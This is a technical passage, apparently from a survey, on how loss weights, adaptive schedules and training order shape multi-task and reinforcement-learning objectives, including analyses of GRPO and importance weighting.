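which is the squared length of the projection of $\hat y_i$ onto s. Before squaring, the possible combinations of projections form the surface of an ellipsoid. Squaring removes the signs, because a task can use a feature just as well with a negative coefficient. This folds the ellipsoid onto itself and produces $2^{k-1}$ surfaces, or four for three tasks. Two surfaces can meet in a crease that points inward. A supporting plane at the crease would have to be tangent to both of them, which is impossible if they slope differently there.

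Suppose three tasks have $\hat y_i$ of length 1, with an inner product of −0.25 between each pair. The most balanced feature lowers every loss by 0.36, a total of 1.07. Another feature lowers two of the losses by 0.625 each and does nothing for the third, a total of 1.25, so equal weights rank it higher. Unequal weights can't rank the balanced feature first either. The tasks are interchangeable, so if some set of weights ranked it first, the same weights in any other order would too, and so would the average over all orders, which is equal weights.

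The paper's three-task illustration is less convincing, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. With the coordinates in the appendix, the supposedly Pareto-optimal crease lowers each loss by about 0.22, while another feature lowers all three by more (0.96, 0.24 and 0.24).

Hu and colleagues prove that, for q = 1, fixed weights reach the whole front if the signs of some targets can be flipped so that no two of the $\hat y_i$ have a negative inner product. They also prove that this condition is necessary, though for more than three tasks the proof needs extra assumptions about the shape of the front. In the numerical case above, flipping one target fixes two of the pairs but leaves the third negative, so the condition fails. With two tasks, one flip is always enough, so in this model fixed weights can miss part of the front only when there are at least three tasks. A similar condition, on the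 inverse of the matrix of inner products, applies when q = k − 1. Hu and colleagues leave the cases between q = 1 and q = k − 1 open.

If the $\hat y_i$ point in random directions, the probability that they meet the q = 1 condition falls exponentially with the square of the number of tasks. Hu and colleagues infer that the condition rarely holds in practice. But the directions aren't random for real tasks, because developers often train related tasks together, and tasks with positively correlated targets meet the condition without any flipping.

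They also tested three tasks from a robotics dataset, in which the model predicts torques from positions, velocities and accelerations. They trained 100,000 one-feature models with random fixed weights, and the results clustered at the corners and along parts of the edges of the front. Two adaptive methods ended near the centre. One was the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which at each step uses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible and stops when that gradient is zero. Reaching the centre does not mean that such a method is designed to find it. In the two-dip example, it would stop at once at any x between −1 and 1, because some weights make the gradients cancel at each of those points.

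It is unclear how far this carries over to large nonlinear networks. *AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges the theoretical limit but cites several large experiments in which fixed weights matched or beat more complicated methods. One possible reason is that there is little trade-off between tasks in a large enough network. A later section discusses these comparisons.

### When one model can fit every task

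Suppose some model θ* reaches the lowest possible loss on every task at once. Then for any positive weights,

$$\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta) \ge \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta^*)$$

with equality only if θ also reaches the lowest loss on every task. All positive weights therefore share the same minimisers, and the front is a single point. In the two-dip example, it would be enough to give each task its own parameter, with one going to 1 and the other to −1.

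Hu and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can fit all its training data exactly if it has as many hidden units as the number of examples multiplied by the number of tasks. *Small Towers Make Big Differences* (2020) uses the same kind of argument to justify weighted sums for over-parametrised models, which have more capacity than they need. The translation models of Xin and colleagues were not over-parametrised in this sense, since their training losses still formed a clear trade-off front.

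Many parameter settings may fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new data, and the loss weights could determine which of them training finds. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each and loss weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network classified an image as a dog. Over the course of 1,000 passes through the data, that rate became indistinguishable from the rate under unweighted training for most of the ratios.

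The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. When the language model BERT was trained to recognise paraphrases, its predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers usually stop after three or four. By contrast, removing examples of one class had a lasting effect on the predictions, and weighting the remaining examples did not undo it. A schedule that never shows the model some of the data can therefore have a lasting effect that changing the weights on the same data does not.

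Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of the fading. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for a correctly classified example is roughly $e^{-z}$, where z is the margin by which the model gets it right. This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins. A weight w turns it into

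$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}$$

so even a weight of 256 only shifts the margin by 5.5, which matters less and less as margins grow. In the linear case the boundary between the classes approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that repeating an example, which amounts to giving it a whole-number weight, doesn't move that boundary.

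Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the exponential rather than to the size of the model. If the loss falls off like 1/z instead, a weight of 256 rescales the margin by a factor of 256, and this effect does not fade. They prove that the boundary of a linear classifier then depends on the weights. In their neural network experiments, a weighted loss of this type beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Under their theory, however, a class ten times rarer than the other should get a weight of around 1,000 instead of 10, so the weights no longer represent the relative priority of the classes.

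*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies schedules that change their weights during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, here means ordinary unweighted training. The paper's simplest theorem covers linear models with squared error and more parameters than examples. Suppose task A has the single input (1, 0, 0) with target 1, task B has the single input (1, 1, 0) with target 0, and all three parameters start at zero. Each gradient step adds a multiple of one of the inputs, so the third parameter stays at zero. Parameters of (1, −1, 5) would fit both tasks, but training can't reach them. Any schedule that drives both losses to zero must end at (1, −1, 0), even one that always trains whichever task has the higher loss.

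The theorem requires linearly independent inputs and plain gradient descent. Adam rescales its steps, so they may not be combinations of the inputs, although Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of weights fade under Adam as well. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks, but only for extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear models around their starting point. They also assume that each example's weight settles at a positive value, which doesn't happen under a rule that keeps switching all its weight to whichever task is doing worse.

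Penalising large changes to the parameters can make the weights matter again, but only if the penalty is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the data. If the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions end up within about √ε of those from unweighted training. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear model and six images of digits. Unweighted, weighted and adaptive training all reached the same parameters under a weak penalty, but not under one 100 times stronger.

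All these results describe the end of long training runs. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examine earlier training. They trained a small network on four classes of digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without loss re-weighting, the network learned to separate the two common classes by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other only at step 183. With re-weighting, it had learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

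In their simplified linear model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the product of its strength in the data and its effective weight. With a 10 to 1 imbalance, the distinction between the rare classes takes about √10, or 3.2, times as long to learn as the one between the common classes. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the times equal. Training to completion produces the same model under either weighting, but stopping at step 100 would not. Zhai and colleagues are less optimistic about early stopping, citing benchmarks where reweighting with early stopping still did not significantly improve results on new data. The digit experiment's step counts come from the training images, so they show that the model learned those images faster, but not necessarily that it predicts better on others.

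## Deriving what an adaptive schedule optimises

An adaptive schedule can have a single objective even though its weights keep changing. In the two-dip example, always training on the task with the larger loss amounted to minimising the larger of the two losses. When a schedule computes its weights from the current losses, a short calculation shows whether such an objective exists and often what it is.

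### The test

Let the schedule give task i the weight $w_i(L_1,\dots,L_k)$. Suppose also that the steps are small and the noise averages out, so that the parameters move in the direction $-\sum_i w_i\nabla L_i$. For any smooth function U of the losses, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, U(L_1,\dots,L_k) = \sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial L_i}\,\nabla L_i$$

*Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) uses this formula in the usual direction, deriving the weights from a function of several rewards that the developer chooses. An adaptive schedule already provides the weights, so we need to find a function U with $\partial U/\partial L_i = w_i$ for every task. Such a U is a potential function, and each update is then a gradient step on it.

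The second derivatives of a smooth function do not depend on the order of differentiation, so a potential can exist only if

$$\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial L_j} = \frac{\partial w_j}{\partial L_i} \quad\text{for every pair of tasks}$$

For U to exist, a small rise in the French loss must change Romanian's weight by as much as the same rise in the Romanian loss changes French's weight. If the weights are smooth for all positive losses, this condition is also sufficient. Integrating $\sum_i w_i\,dL_i$ along a path from some reference point then gives U, and the condition guarantees that every path to the same point gives the same total.

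When a rule fails, no function of the losses has gradients equal to the rule's updates. Some other function of the parameters might, but only if the task gradients are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a combination of the others. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) assumes that they are independent except at points where some weights make them cancel, and reports supporting measurements on two datasets. In a model with one parameter, however, the gradients are always dependent, and any rule that depends only on that parameter is the gradient of its own integral.

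### Rules that pass

If each task's weight depends only on its own loss, both cross-derivatives are zero, so the rule has a potential, which is a sum of one term per task. Weighting each task by its loss gives $\tfrac12\sum_i L_i^2$. Weighting it by $1/L_i$ gives $\sum_i \log L_i$, and halving a loss then lowers the objective by the same amount whether the loss was large or small.

Self-paced learning applies this idea to single examples. In its simplest form, it trains only on examples whose loss is below a cut-off λ. Each example therefore contributes min(loss, λ) to the potential, and reducing a loss that stays above λ doesn't change the potential. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) proves convergence to critical points of this implicit objective under mild conditions, which supports treating it as what self-paced learning optimises.

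Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, work in the opposite direction, deriving the example weights implicit in familiar losses. They write each loss's gradient in terms of the margin between the labelled class's score and the other classes' scores. If the model gives the labelled class probability p, cross-entropy weights the example by 1 − p and mean absolute error weights it by p(1 − p). With 100 classes, p starts near 0.01, so the weight under mean absolute error starts about 100 times smaller than under cross-entropy. In their test on 100 image classes, mean absolute error reached 10% accuracy and cross-entropy 71%. With ten classes, the two losses reached about the same accuracy.

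Softmax weights depend on every task's loss and still pass:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}, \qquad \frac{\partial w_i}{\partial L_j} = -\frac{w_i w_j}{\tau}$$

The derivative is the same with i and j exchanged. The potential is the log-sum-exp,

$$U = \tau \log \sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$$

which is the smoothed maximum of the previous section with equal factors. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) gives the bounds for τ = 1, where U is at least the largest loss and exceeds it by at most log n for n tasks. With losses of 1 and 3, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88 and U is 3.13. A small τ brings U closer to the maximum. A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, and the rule then behaves like minimising the average. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) treats this whole range as one family of objectives.

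### The same path at another speed

Now make the weights proportional to the losses and rescale them to sum to one, as a sampler must. With S for the sum of the losses, $w_i = L_i/S$ and

$$\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial L_j} = -\frac{L_i}{S^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial w_j}{\partial L_i} = -\frac{L_j}{S^2}$$

These differ unless the two losses are equal, so the rule fails. But the weights are $1/S$ times the gradient of $\tfrac12\sum_i L_i^2$, and dividing every weight by the same number changes only the step length. With small steps, the parameters follow the path of gradient descent on half the sum of squared losses, at a speed that varies with $S$. In the two-dip example, this potential has a minimum at the balanced point, unlike any fixed weighted sum.

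Prioritised experience replay has a varying speed for the same reason. Experience replay stores moments from an agent's past and trains on them repeatedly, and the prioritised version favours moments where the agent's prediction was most wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved a general theorem about such samplers. Suppose the program draws item i in proportion to a priority $r_i$ and trains on the loss $\ell_2$. The expected gradient is the same as under uniform sampling with another loss $\ell_1$ if

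$$\nabla \ell_1(i) = \frac{r_i}{\lambda}\,\nabla \ell_2(i)$$

where λ is the average priority. Take the absolute error as both the priority and the loss. The gradient of the absolute error is +1 or −1, so multiplying it by the priority gives the error itself, which is the gradient of half the squared error. Sampling by absolute error and minimising absolute error is therefore, apart from λ, ordinary least squares. Since λ depends on all the current errors, it changes the speed during training.

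Fujimoto and colleagues also give a construction that works for any priorities. It multiplies each loss by its priority and treats the priority as a constant when taking the gradient. This gives a matching loss for any single step, but the constants are out of date after the step. Having a matching loss at each step is a much weaker result than having one potential for the whole run.

With two tasks, the weights can always be rescaled to give a potential U locally, provided they are smooth and not both zero. Each pair of losses lies on a curve along which small changes in the losses leave their sum under the current weights unchanged. Numbering these curves in order gives U. Multiplying both weights by a common factor does not change the curves.

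Take a curriculum in which arithmetic always has weight 1 and algebra has weight $e^{-L_1}$, where $L_1$ is the arithmetic loss, so that algebra gets more training as arithmetic improves. The cross-derivatives are 0 and $-e^{-L_1}$, and the rule fails. Multiplying both weights by $e^{L_1}$ turns them into $e^{L_1}$ and 1, the gradient of

$$U = e^{L_1} + L_2$$

So this curriculum follows the path of an objective that penalises a high arithmetic loss very heavily.

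### Three tasks and no objective

With three tasks, the surfaces that would replace these curves may not fit together. If some factor turns the weights into a gradient, the weights must satisfy

$$w_1\!\left(\frac{\partial w_3}{\partial L_2}-\frac{\partial w_2}{\partial L_3}\right) + w_2\!\left(\frac{\partial w_1}{\partial L_3}-\frac{\partial w_3}{\partial L_1}\right) + w_3\!\left(\frac{\partial w_2}{\partial L_1}-\frac{\partial w_1}{\partial L_2}\right) = 0$$

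Suppose a schedule for three tasks weights each task by the next task's loss, so the weights are $(L_2, L_3, L_1)$. Every bracket in the integrability condition then equals −1, and the left side is $-(L_1+L_2+L_3)$. This is never zero for positive losses, so no rescaling of the weights gives this rule a potential.

The rows below show why, using a loop of trades between losses. Each row's trade lowers the weighted sum of the losses under the weights at the start of that row.

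| Losses | Weights | Next losses | Change in weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | −1 |
| (2, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | −1 |
| (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 1) | −1 |
| (3, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 3, 1) | −1 |
| (2, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 2) | −1 |
| (1, 3, 2) | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 3) | −1 |

After six improvements, the losses are back where they started. The weights shift during each move, but every part of the move still counts as an improvement. A potential would have to fall throughout the loop and still end at its original value, which is impossible. So no single number can measure progress as the rule defines it. Training might never follow this loop, because the gradients may not allow those moves.

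Nobody is likely to use that particular rule, but the curriculum above has the same problem once it has a third stage. Suppose that stage is calculus, with weight $e^{-L_2}$, which rises as the algebra loss falls. The left side of the condition is then $-e^{-L_2}(1+e^{-L_1})$, which is also never zero. A sensible chain of prerequisites can therefore have no objective at all, even though each step trains on an ordinary weighted sum of losses.

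### Rules based on gradients or recent progress

*DeepMTL2R* (2026) describes the typical update of the 21 multi-task algorithms in its software library as a weighted sum of task gradients, with weights that add up to one. In many of these algorithms, the weights depend on the gradients. Two models can have the same losses but different gradients, so the test has to treat the update as a function of the parameters. It requires that changing parameter a affects the update of parameter b exactly as changing b affects the update of a. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) used this version of the test to prove that a common update rule in reinforcement learning is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

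Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, studied training with an auxiliary task that matters only if it helps the main task. Their simplest rule adds the auxiliary gradient when it points less than 90 degrees away from the main one and ignores it otherwise. They gave a counterexample showing that the resulting updates need not be the gradient of any loss. The main loss is $a\theta_1$ everywhere. The auxiliary loss is $a\theta_1$ inside the square where $\theta_1$ is between 1 and 2 and $\theta_2$ is between 0 and 1, and zero outside. If the updates were the gradient of a loss, adding them up along any path from (0, 0) to (2, 2) would give the same total. But the total is $2a$ going up and then right, and $3a$ going right and then up, because the second path passes through the square.

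This example doesn't quite work as a test of the rule. The auxiliary loss jumps at the edges of the square, and summing gradients misses those jumps, so the two totals would differ even for a program that always added both gradients. The rule also never ignores a nonzero auxiliary gradient here.

The conclusion still holds with smooth losses. Let the main loss be $\theta_1$ and the auxiliary loss $\tfrac12\theta_1^2+\theta_2$. When $\theta_1$ is negative, the gradients conflict and the rule excludes the auxiliary task, so increasing $\theta_2$ adds nothing to the total. When $\theta_1$ is positive, the rule uses both tasks, and increasing $\theta_2$ by 1 adds 1. From (−1, 0) to (1, 1), the total is 2.5 if $\theta_2$ increases first and 3.5 if $\theta_1$ increases first.

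Although the rule has no potential, Du and colleagues prove that with small enough steps it converges to a critical point of the main loss. The rule uses the auxiliary gradient only when it does not oppose the main one, so the main loss falls at every step until its gradient is zero. The main loss does not determine the path the parameters take, and the proof does not bound how long convergence takes. In one of their toy examples, the auxiliary task slowed training by moving the parameters into a flat region.

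Rules based on recent progress also depend on the history of training. *FAMO* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) is designed to lower every task's loss by the same percentage per step. It keeps a running score for each task, lowers the score when that task's log loss has fallen quickly, and converts the scores into weights. Two runs can reach the same parameters with different scores and take different next steps, so the update is not a function of the parameters alone and therefore cannot be the gradient of such a function.

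Liu and colleagues show that, in the limit of small steps, every minimum of $\sum_i \log L_i$ is a point where FAMO's update rule can come to rest. This result depends on a decay term that slowly pulls the scores back to zero. Without it, the rule could rest at many points on the Pareto front, as the multiple-gradient descent algorithm can. The default decay is 0.001, so a run may well stop before the decay has had much effect. A resting point also need not be a minimum, so the result does not prove that FAMO minimises the sum of log losses.

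### Right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning of language models gives cleaner results, because a common kind of training needs only one number per prompt. The model attempts a problem several times and a checker gives each answer a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The pass rate p is the probability that an answer is right. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, then

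$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

so a program can estimate the gradient of p by sampling answers and making the right ones more likely. With uniform sampling of prompts, this climbs the average pass rate.

Suppose the program instead samples prompts in proportion to 1/p. The average update over the prompts is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_x \frac{1}{p_x}\nabla p_x = \frac{1}{Z}\,\nabla\sum_x \log p_x, \qquad Z = \sum_x \frac{1}{p_x}$$

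The schedule increases the average of log p, and Z affects only how fast it does so. This is the own-loss case with pass rates in place of losses. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 2% on one prompt now improves the objective as much as raising it from 50% to 100% on another.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the objectives of several popular algorithms in this way. They consider objectives of the form "average of h(p)", whose gradient gives each prompt the weight h′(p). One algorithm samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. A right answer y turns up among the right answers with probability $\pi(y\mid x)/p$, so the average update is

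$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ right}\big] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla\log p$$

This is exact if the program keeps sampling until it has a set number of right answers. If the program instead stops after M attempts and skips prompts with no success, the weight is $(1-(1-p)^M)/p$, which never exceeds M. The objective is then $\sum_{k=1}^{M}\tfrac1k\,\text{pass@}k$, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. *RL2ML* (2026) gives the same sum as the objective of a related method. With M = 1 the sum is the ordinary pass rate, and as M grows it approaches log p plus a constant.

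Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt. It scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and then raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers the rest. Davis and Recht first replace the group's statistics by the true values, which are p and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over all answers is zero, so subtracting p does not change the expected update:

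$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi\right] = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big)$$

GRPO therefore roughly climbs the average of $\arcsin\sqrt p$.

The accuracy of this approximation depends on the group size. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compute the exact update for finite groups. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every score is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. At a pass rate of 5%, two thirds of groups of eight are uniform in this way, and the expected update is 54% of its large-group value. Reaching 95% of that value would take groups of 69. The table compares the weights the methods give to $\nabla p$.

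| Method | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Training on right answers only, 8 attempts | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Idealised GRPO gives equal extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves and prompts it nearly always fails. With groups of eight responses, most of this extra weight disappears.

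It is unclear whether any of these objectives is better than the plain average. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer one. As with loss weights, the choice matters only when prompts compete or training stops early. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that log p is the principled choice, because maximum likelihood is the standard method in supervised learning, and treats the average pass rate as a first approximation to it. The two papers disagree partly about what counts as the data. Davis and Recht say that log p has no natural maximum-likelihood interpretation when a prompt has several right answers. In the later paper, correctness is the observed outcome and the answer is a hidden variable. This removes that objection but does not show that a developer should value pass rates on a log scale.

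*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to design a sampler. Differentiating the average of f(p) gives each prompt the weight f′(p), which the paper splits into two factors, one applied by sampling and the other by multiplying the gradient. For log p, the weight is 1/p, so a program can sample answers in proportion to 1/p, multiply the gradient by 1/p, or use $1/\sqrt p$ for both. Extra answers change the objective only if the program sums their gradients. If it averages them within each prompt, the extra answers only reduce noise.

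Multiplying the gradient has no effect when a hard prompt has no right answers in its group, because there is no gradient to multiply. Sampling until the first right answer avoids this and takes 1/p attempts on average, so it produces the required allocation without estimating p. But pure 1/p sampling was too aggressive in their experiments, where hard prompts came to dominate the batches.

The most successful variant keeps sampling until it has enough right and wrong answers, up to 32 attempts, and then trains on four of them. On a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, it averaged 47.6% on four sets of test problems, while GRPO scored 45.3% with groups of four, 46.1% with eight and 47.3% with sixteen. The variant also beat GRPO with groups of four on three other models, by 1.1 to 1.3 points. It needed about as many attempts as GRPO with groups of eight to ten. However, each step on the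 1.5-billion-parameter model took 2.8 times as long as a step of GRPO with groups of four.

This result is weak evidence for the log objective, because the variant that won does not climb log p. Suppose it always trains on two right and two wrong answers and scores each by R − p, as in the paper's pseudocode. Right answers contribute $\nabla p/p$ on average and wrong ones $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, so the expected update is

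$$\frac12\left(\frac{1-p}{p}+\frac{p}{1-p}\right)\nabla p = \nabla\left(\frac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}-p\right)$$

Like GRPO, this favours both extremes. The paper's text adds a further factor of 1/p, which does not give log p either. The gain may come from the different objective, fewer groups with no signal, or both.

Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, extend the result to GRPO with any sampler that depends only on a prompt's own pass rate. If the sampler favours prompts near a target pass rate, GRPO maximises roughly the number of prompts whose pass rate is above the target, with a soft threshold. Their own sampler moves the target towards harder prompts during training, and since each target has its own objective, the run optimises a sequence of objectives.

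### Replaying the weights

Suppose a training run uses an adaptive schedule and records the weights at every step. A second run starts from the same parameters with the same random numbers, but uses the recorded weights as a pre-set schedule, without measuring anything. The first step has the same model, data and weights in both runs, so it produces the same new model. The same is then true of each later step, so the final models are identical, provided the software is deterministic and the record includes anything else the schedule set, such as how many answers to sample.

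The argument covers every rule in this section, including those with no potential. Any model that an adaptive schedule produces could therefore also be produced by some pre-set schedule. Feedback lets a developer base the weights on current losses or pass rates. To set the same weights in advance, the developer would have to predict how every loss or pass rate would respond to thousands of updates. A trial run can supply some of that information, as in DoReMi, which takes the weights for a large model from a small model's adaptive run.

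Feedback also corrects disturbances. A replay with different random numbers lacks this correction, because its weights were set by the losses of the first run. In the two-dip example, if a replay starts 0.001 away from the original, the gap grows by about 8% per step and the model ends up in one of the dips, whereas the live rule steers it back to the middle. Replay shows that a pre-set schedule can replace an adaptive one. It does not show that fixed weights equal to the schedule's average can replace it, and they fail to do so in this example.

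## Deriving how the order of training changes the result

The earlier run, which trains on French alone for its first half and then on 40% French and 60% Romanian, gives each language the same total exposure as a constant 70/30 mixture. We can be sure that the two runs produce the same model only if swapping the order of French and Romanian training doesn't change the result, a condition that calculus can test exactly.

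### Training as a flow

With very small steps and no noise, the parameters follow a smooth path. If $w_i(t)$ is the weight on task i at time t, and the weights always sum to one, the path satisfies

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_i w_i(t)\,\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

The exposure of task i is $\int w_i(t)\,dt$. A task's gradient flow maps each starting model to the model reached by training on that task alone for a time t. Two tasks' flows commute if training on task 1 for time s and then on task 2 for time t gives the same model as the reverse order, for every starting model and all s and t.

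*Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) states that if every pair of flows commutes, the final model depends only on the exposures. A developer could then finish each task before starting the next and get the same model as from any mixture with the same exposures. The paper also states that if some pair does not commute, two orders with equal exposures produce different final models from some starting models, so the whole schedule matters.

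Tasks commute if they use separate parameters, but two tasks with minima in different places cannot commute if they share a single parameter. Rukhovich and colleagues cite catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages performance on old ones, as evidence that real tasks do not commute.

### The Lie bracket

To see where the order enters, take one step on task 1 and then one on task 2. Write $g_i$ for task i's gradient and $H_i$ for its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, both at the starting point θ. A small move v changes task i's gradient by about $H_i v$. The step on task 1 moves the parameters by $-\eta g_1$, so task 2's gradient is now about $g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1$, and the two steps together give

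$$\theta_{12} \approx \theta - \eta(g_1+g_2) + \eta^2 H_2 g_1$$

The opposite order gives the same expression with $H_1 g_2$ at the end. Subtracting leaves

$$\theta_{12} - \theta_{21} = \eta^2\,(H_2 g_1 - H_1 g_2) + O(\eta^3)$$

The vector $H_2 g_1 - H_1 g_2$ is the Lie bracket of the two tasks. For flows that last $t_1$ and $t_2$, the gap between the two orders' results is $t_1t_2$ times the bracket to leading order. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this expansion with an explicit error bound. The flows commute if the bracket is zero everywhere, which happens when training on each task changes the other's gradient by the same amount.

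The formula is accurate for real networks if the steps are small. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) tested it on actual pairs of steps in small image classifiers and found that the measured gap was within 1% of the predicted gap at learning rates up to 0.01.

### One parameter, two orders

Let $L_1 = \tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and $L_2 = \tfrac12(x+1)^2$, and suppose training starts at x = 0 and spends one unit of time on each task. Training on task 1 first divides the distance to 1 by e, so x moves from 0 to 0.63. Training on task 2 then divides the distance to −1 by e, from 1.63 to 0.60, so x ends at −0.40.

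| Schedule | Final x | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, then task 2 | −0.40 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Task 2, then task 1 | +0.40 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

All three schedules have the same exposures. The bracket is $(x-1)-(x+1) = -2$ everywhere. For phases of length 0.1, it predicts a gap of −0.02 between the two orders, close to the true gap of −0.018. For phases of length 1, it predicts −2, which has the right sign but is 2.5 times the true gap of −0.80.

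The later task has the advantage because earlier training fades. Solving the equation for any schedule of total length T gives

$$x(T) = e^{-T}x(0) + \int_0^T e^{-(T-t)}\,\big(w_1(t)-w_2(t)\big)\,dt$$

Training s units before the end counts $e^{-s}$ times as much as training at the end. When task 2 comes last, its unit of training has a total weight of 0.63, and task 1's has 0.23. Both tasks get the same amount of training, but the end point of −0.40 minimizes a fixed weighted sum with 30% of the weight on task 1 and 70% on task 2.

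### When to train on one task at a time

Suppose a developer has a set amount of training for each task and wants some target loss L to be as low as possible at the end. Take a short stretch of a run that mixes the two tasks, and split it into halves of length ε. Give task 1 an extra weight δ in the first half and take the same amount away in the second, with the opposite changes for task 2. The exposures stay the same. Expanding as before, the parameters at the end of the stretch shift by $\delta\varepsilon^2$ times the bracket, so the target loss changes by about

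$$\delta\varepsilon^2 P, \qquad P = \nabla L \cdot (H_2 g_1 - H_1 g_2)$$

Moving task 1 earlier lowers the target loss if P is negative, and moving task 2 earlier lowers it if P is positive. Either change is possible where a schedule mixes the tasks, so mixing cannot be optimal where P is not zero. This is Rukhovich and colleagues' local optimality result for two tasks: with given exposures, an optimal schedule trains on one task at a time except where P is zero. It can switch from task 1 to task 2 only where P is zero or negative, and back only where P is zero or positive.

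In the one-parameter example, let the target be the plain average of the two losses, which is lowest at x = 0. Then P = −2x. A run that starts at x = 0 can stay there by mixing the tasks evenly. A run that starts at x = 3 and trains for one unit on each task ends at 0.01 if task 1 comes first, at 0.81 if task 2 comes first, and at 0.41 if the tasks are mixed evenly. So a developer who cares equally about both tasks does best from x = 3 by training on task 1 and then task 2.

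The result can show that a schedule is not optimal, but it doesn't produce an optimal one, because P depends on the parameters and the parameters depend on the schedule. It is also local, so it becomes less accurate as phases get longer. Rukhovich and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss for random quadratic losses with 100 parameters. On a scale where 1 is exact, the agreement fell from 0.997 for phases of length 0.001 to about 0.77 for phases of length 0.1.

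*Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco, 2024) solves for a whole schedule in a model simple enough to make this possible. A small "student" network learns to imitate two "teacher" networks, one per task. The tasks share the student's first layer but have separate output weights. The student first learns task 1 almost perfectly. It then has a limited time to learn task 2, during which the schedule may return to task 1.

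When the inputs have very many dimensions, a handful of equations describe the course of training. Mori and colleagues ran these equations forwards to get the final errors, then worked backwards to find how a small change at each moment would affect those errors. At each moment, they chose the task that would help most to train on. They repeated this process until the choices stopped changing. The resulting schedule trains only on the new task at first and brings the old one back later. It beat both training on the new task alone and strictly alternating between the two.

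This calculation is more relevant to the claim about weighted sums than to the one-task-at-a-time rule. The goal was to lower the equally weighted sum of the two final errors, and a schedule with equal weights was not the best way to do that in the time available. The calculation cannot test the one-task-at-a-time rule because it allowed only one task at any moment and could approximate a mixture only by switching rapidly.

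### What the length of a step adds

Real training takes steps of finite length, and their effect differs between joint and sequential training. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, derives the difference by backward error analysis, which looks for a smooth flow that passes through the models that the discrete steps produce. One gradient step of size h on a loss L closely follows the flow of $L + \tfrac{h}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$. For a joint step on $L_1 + L_2$, expanding the square gives

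$$L_1 + L_2 + \frac{h}{4}\|g_1\|^2 + \frac{h}{4}\|g_2\|^2 + \frac{h}{2}\,g_1\cdot g_2$$

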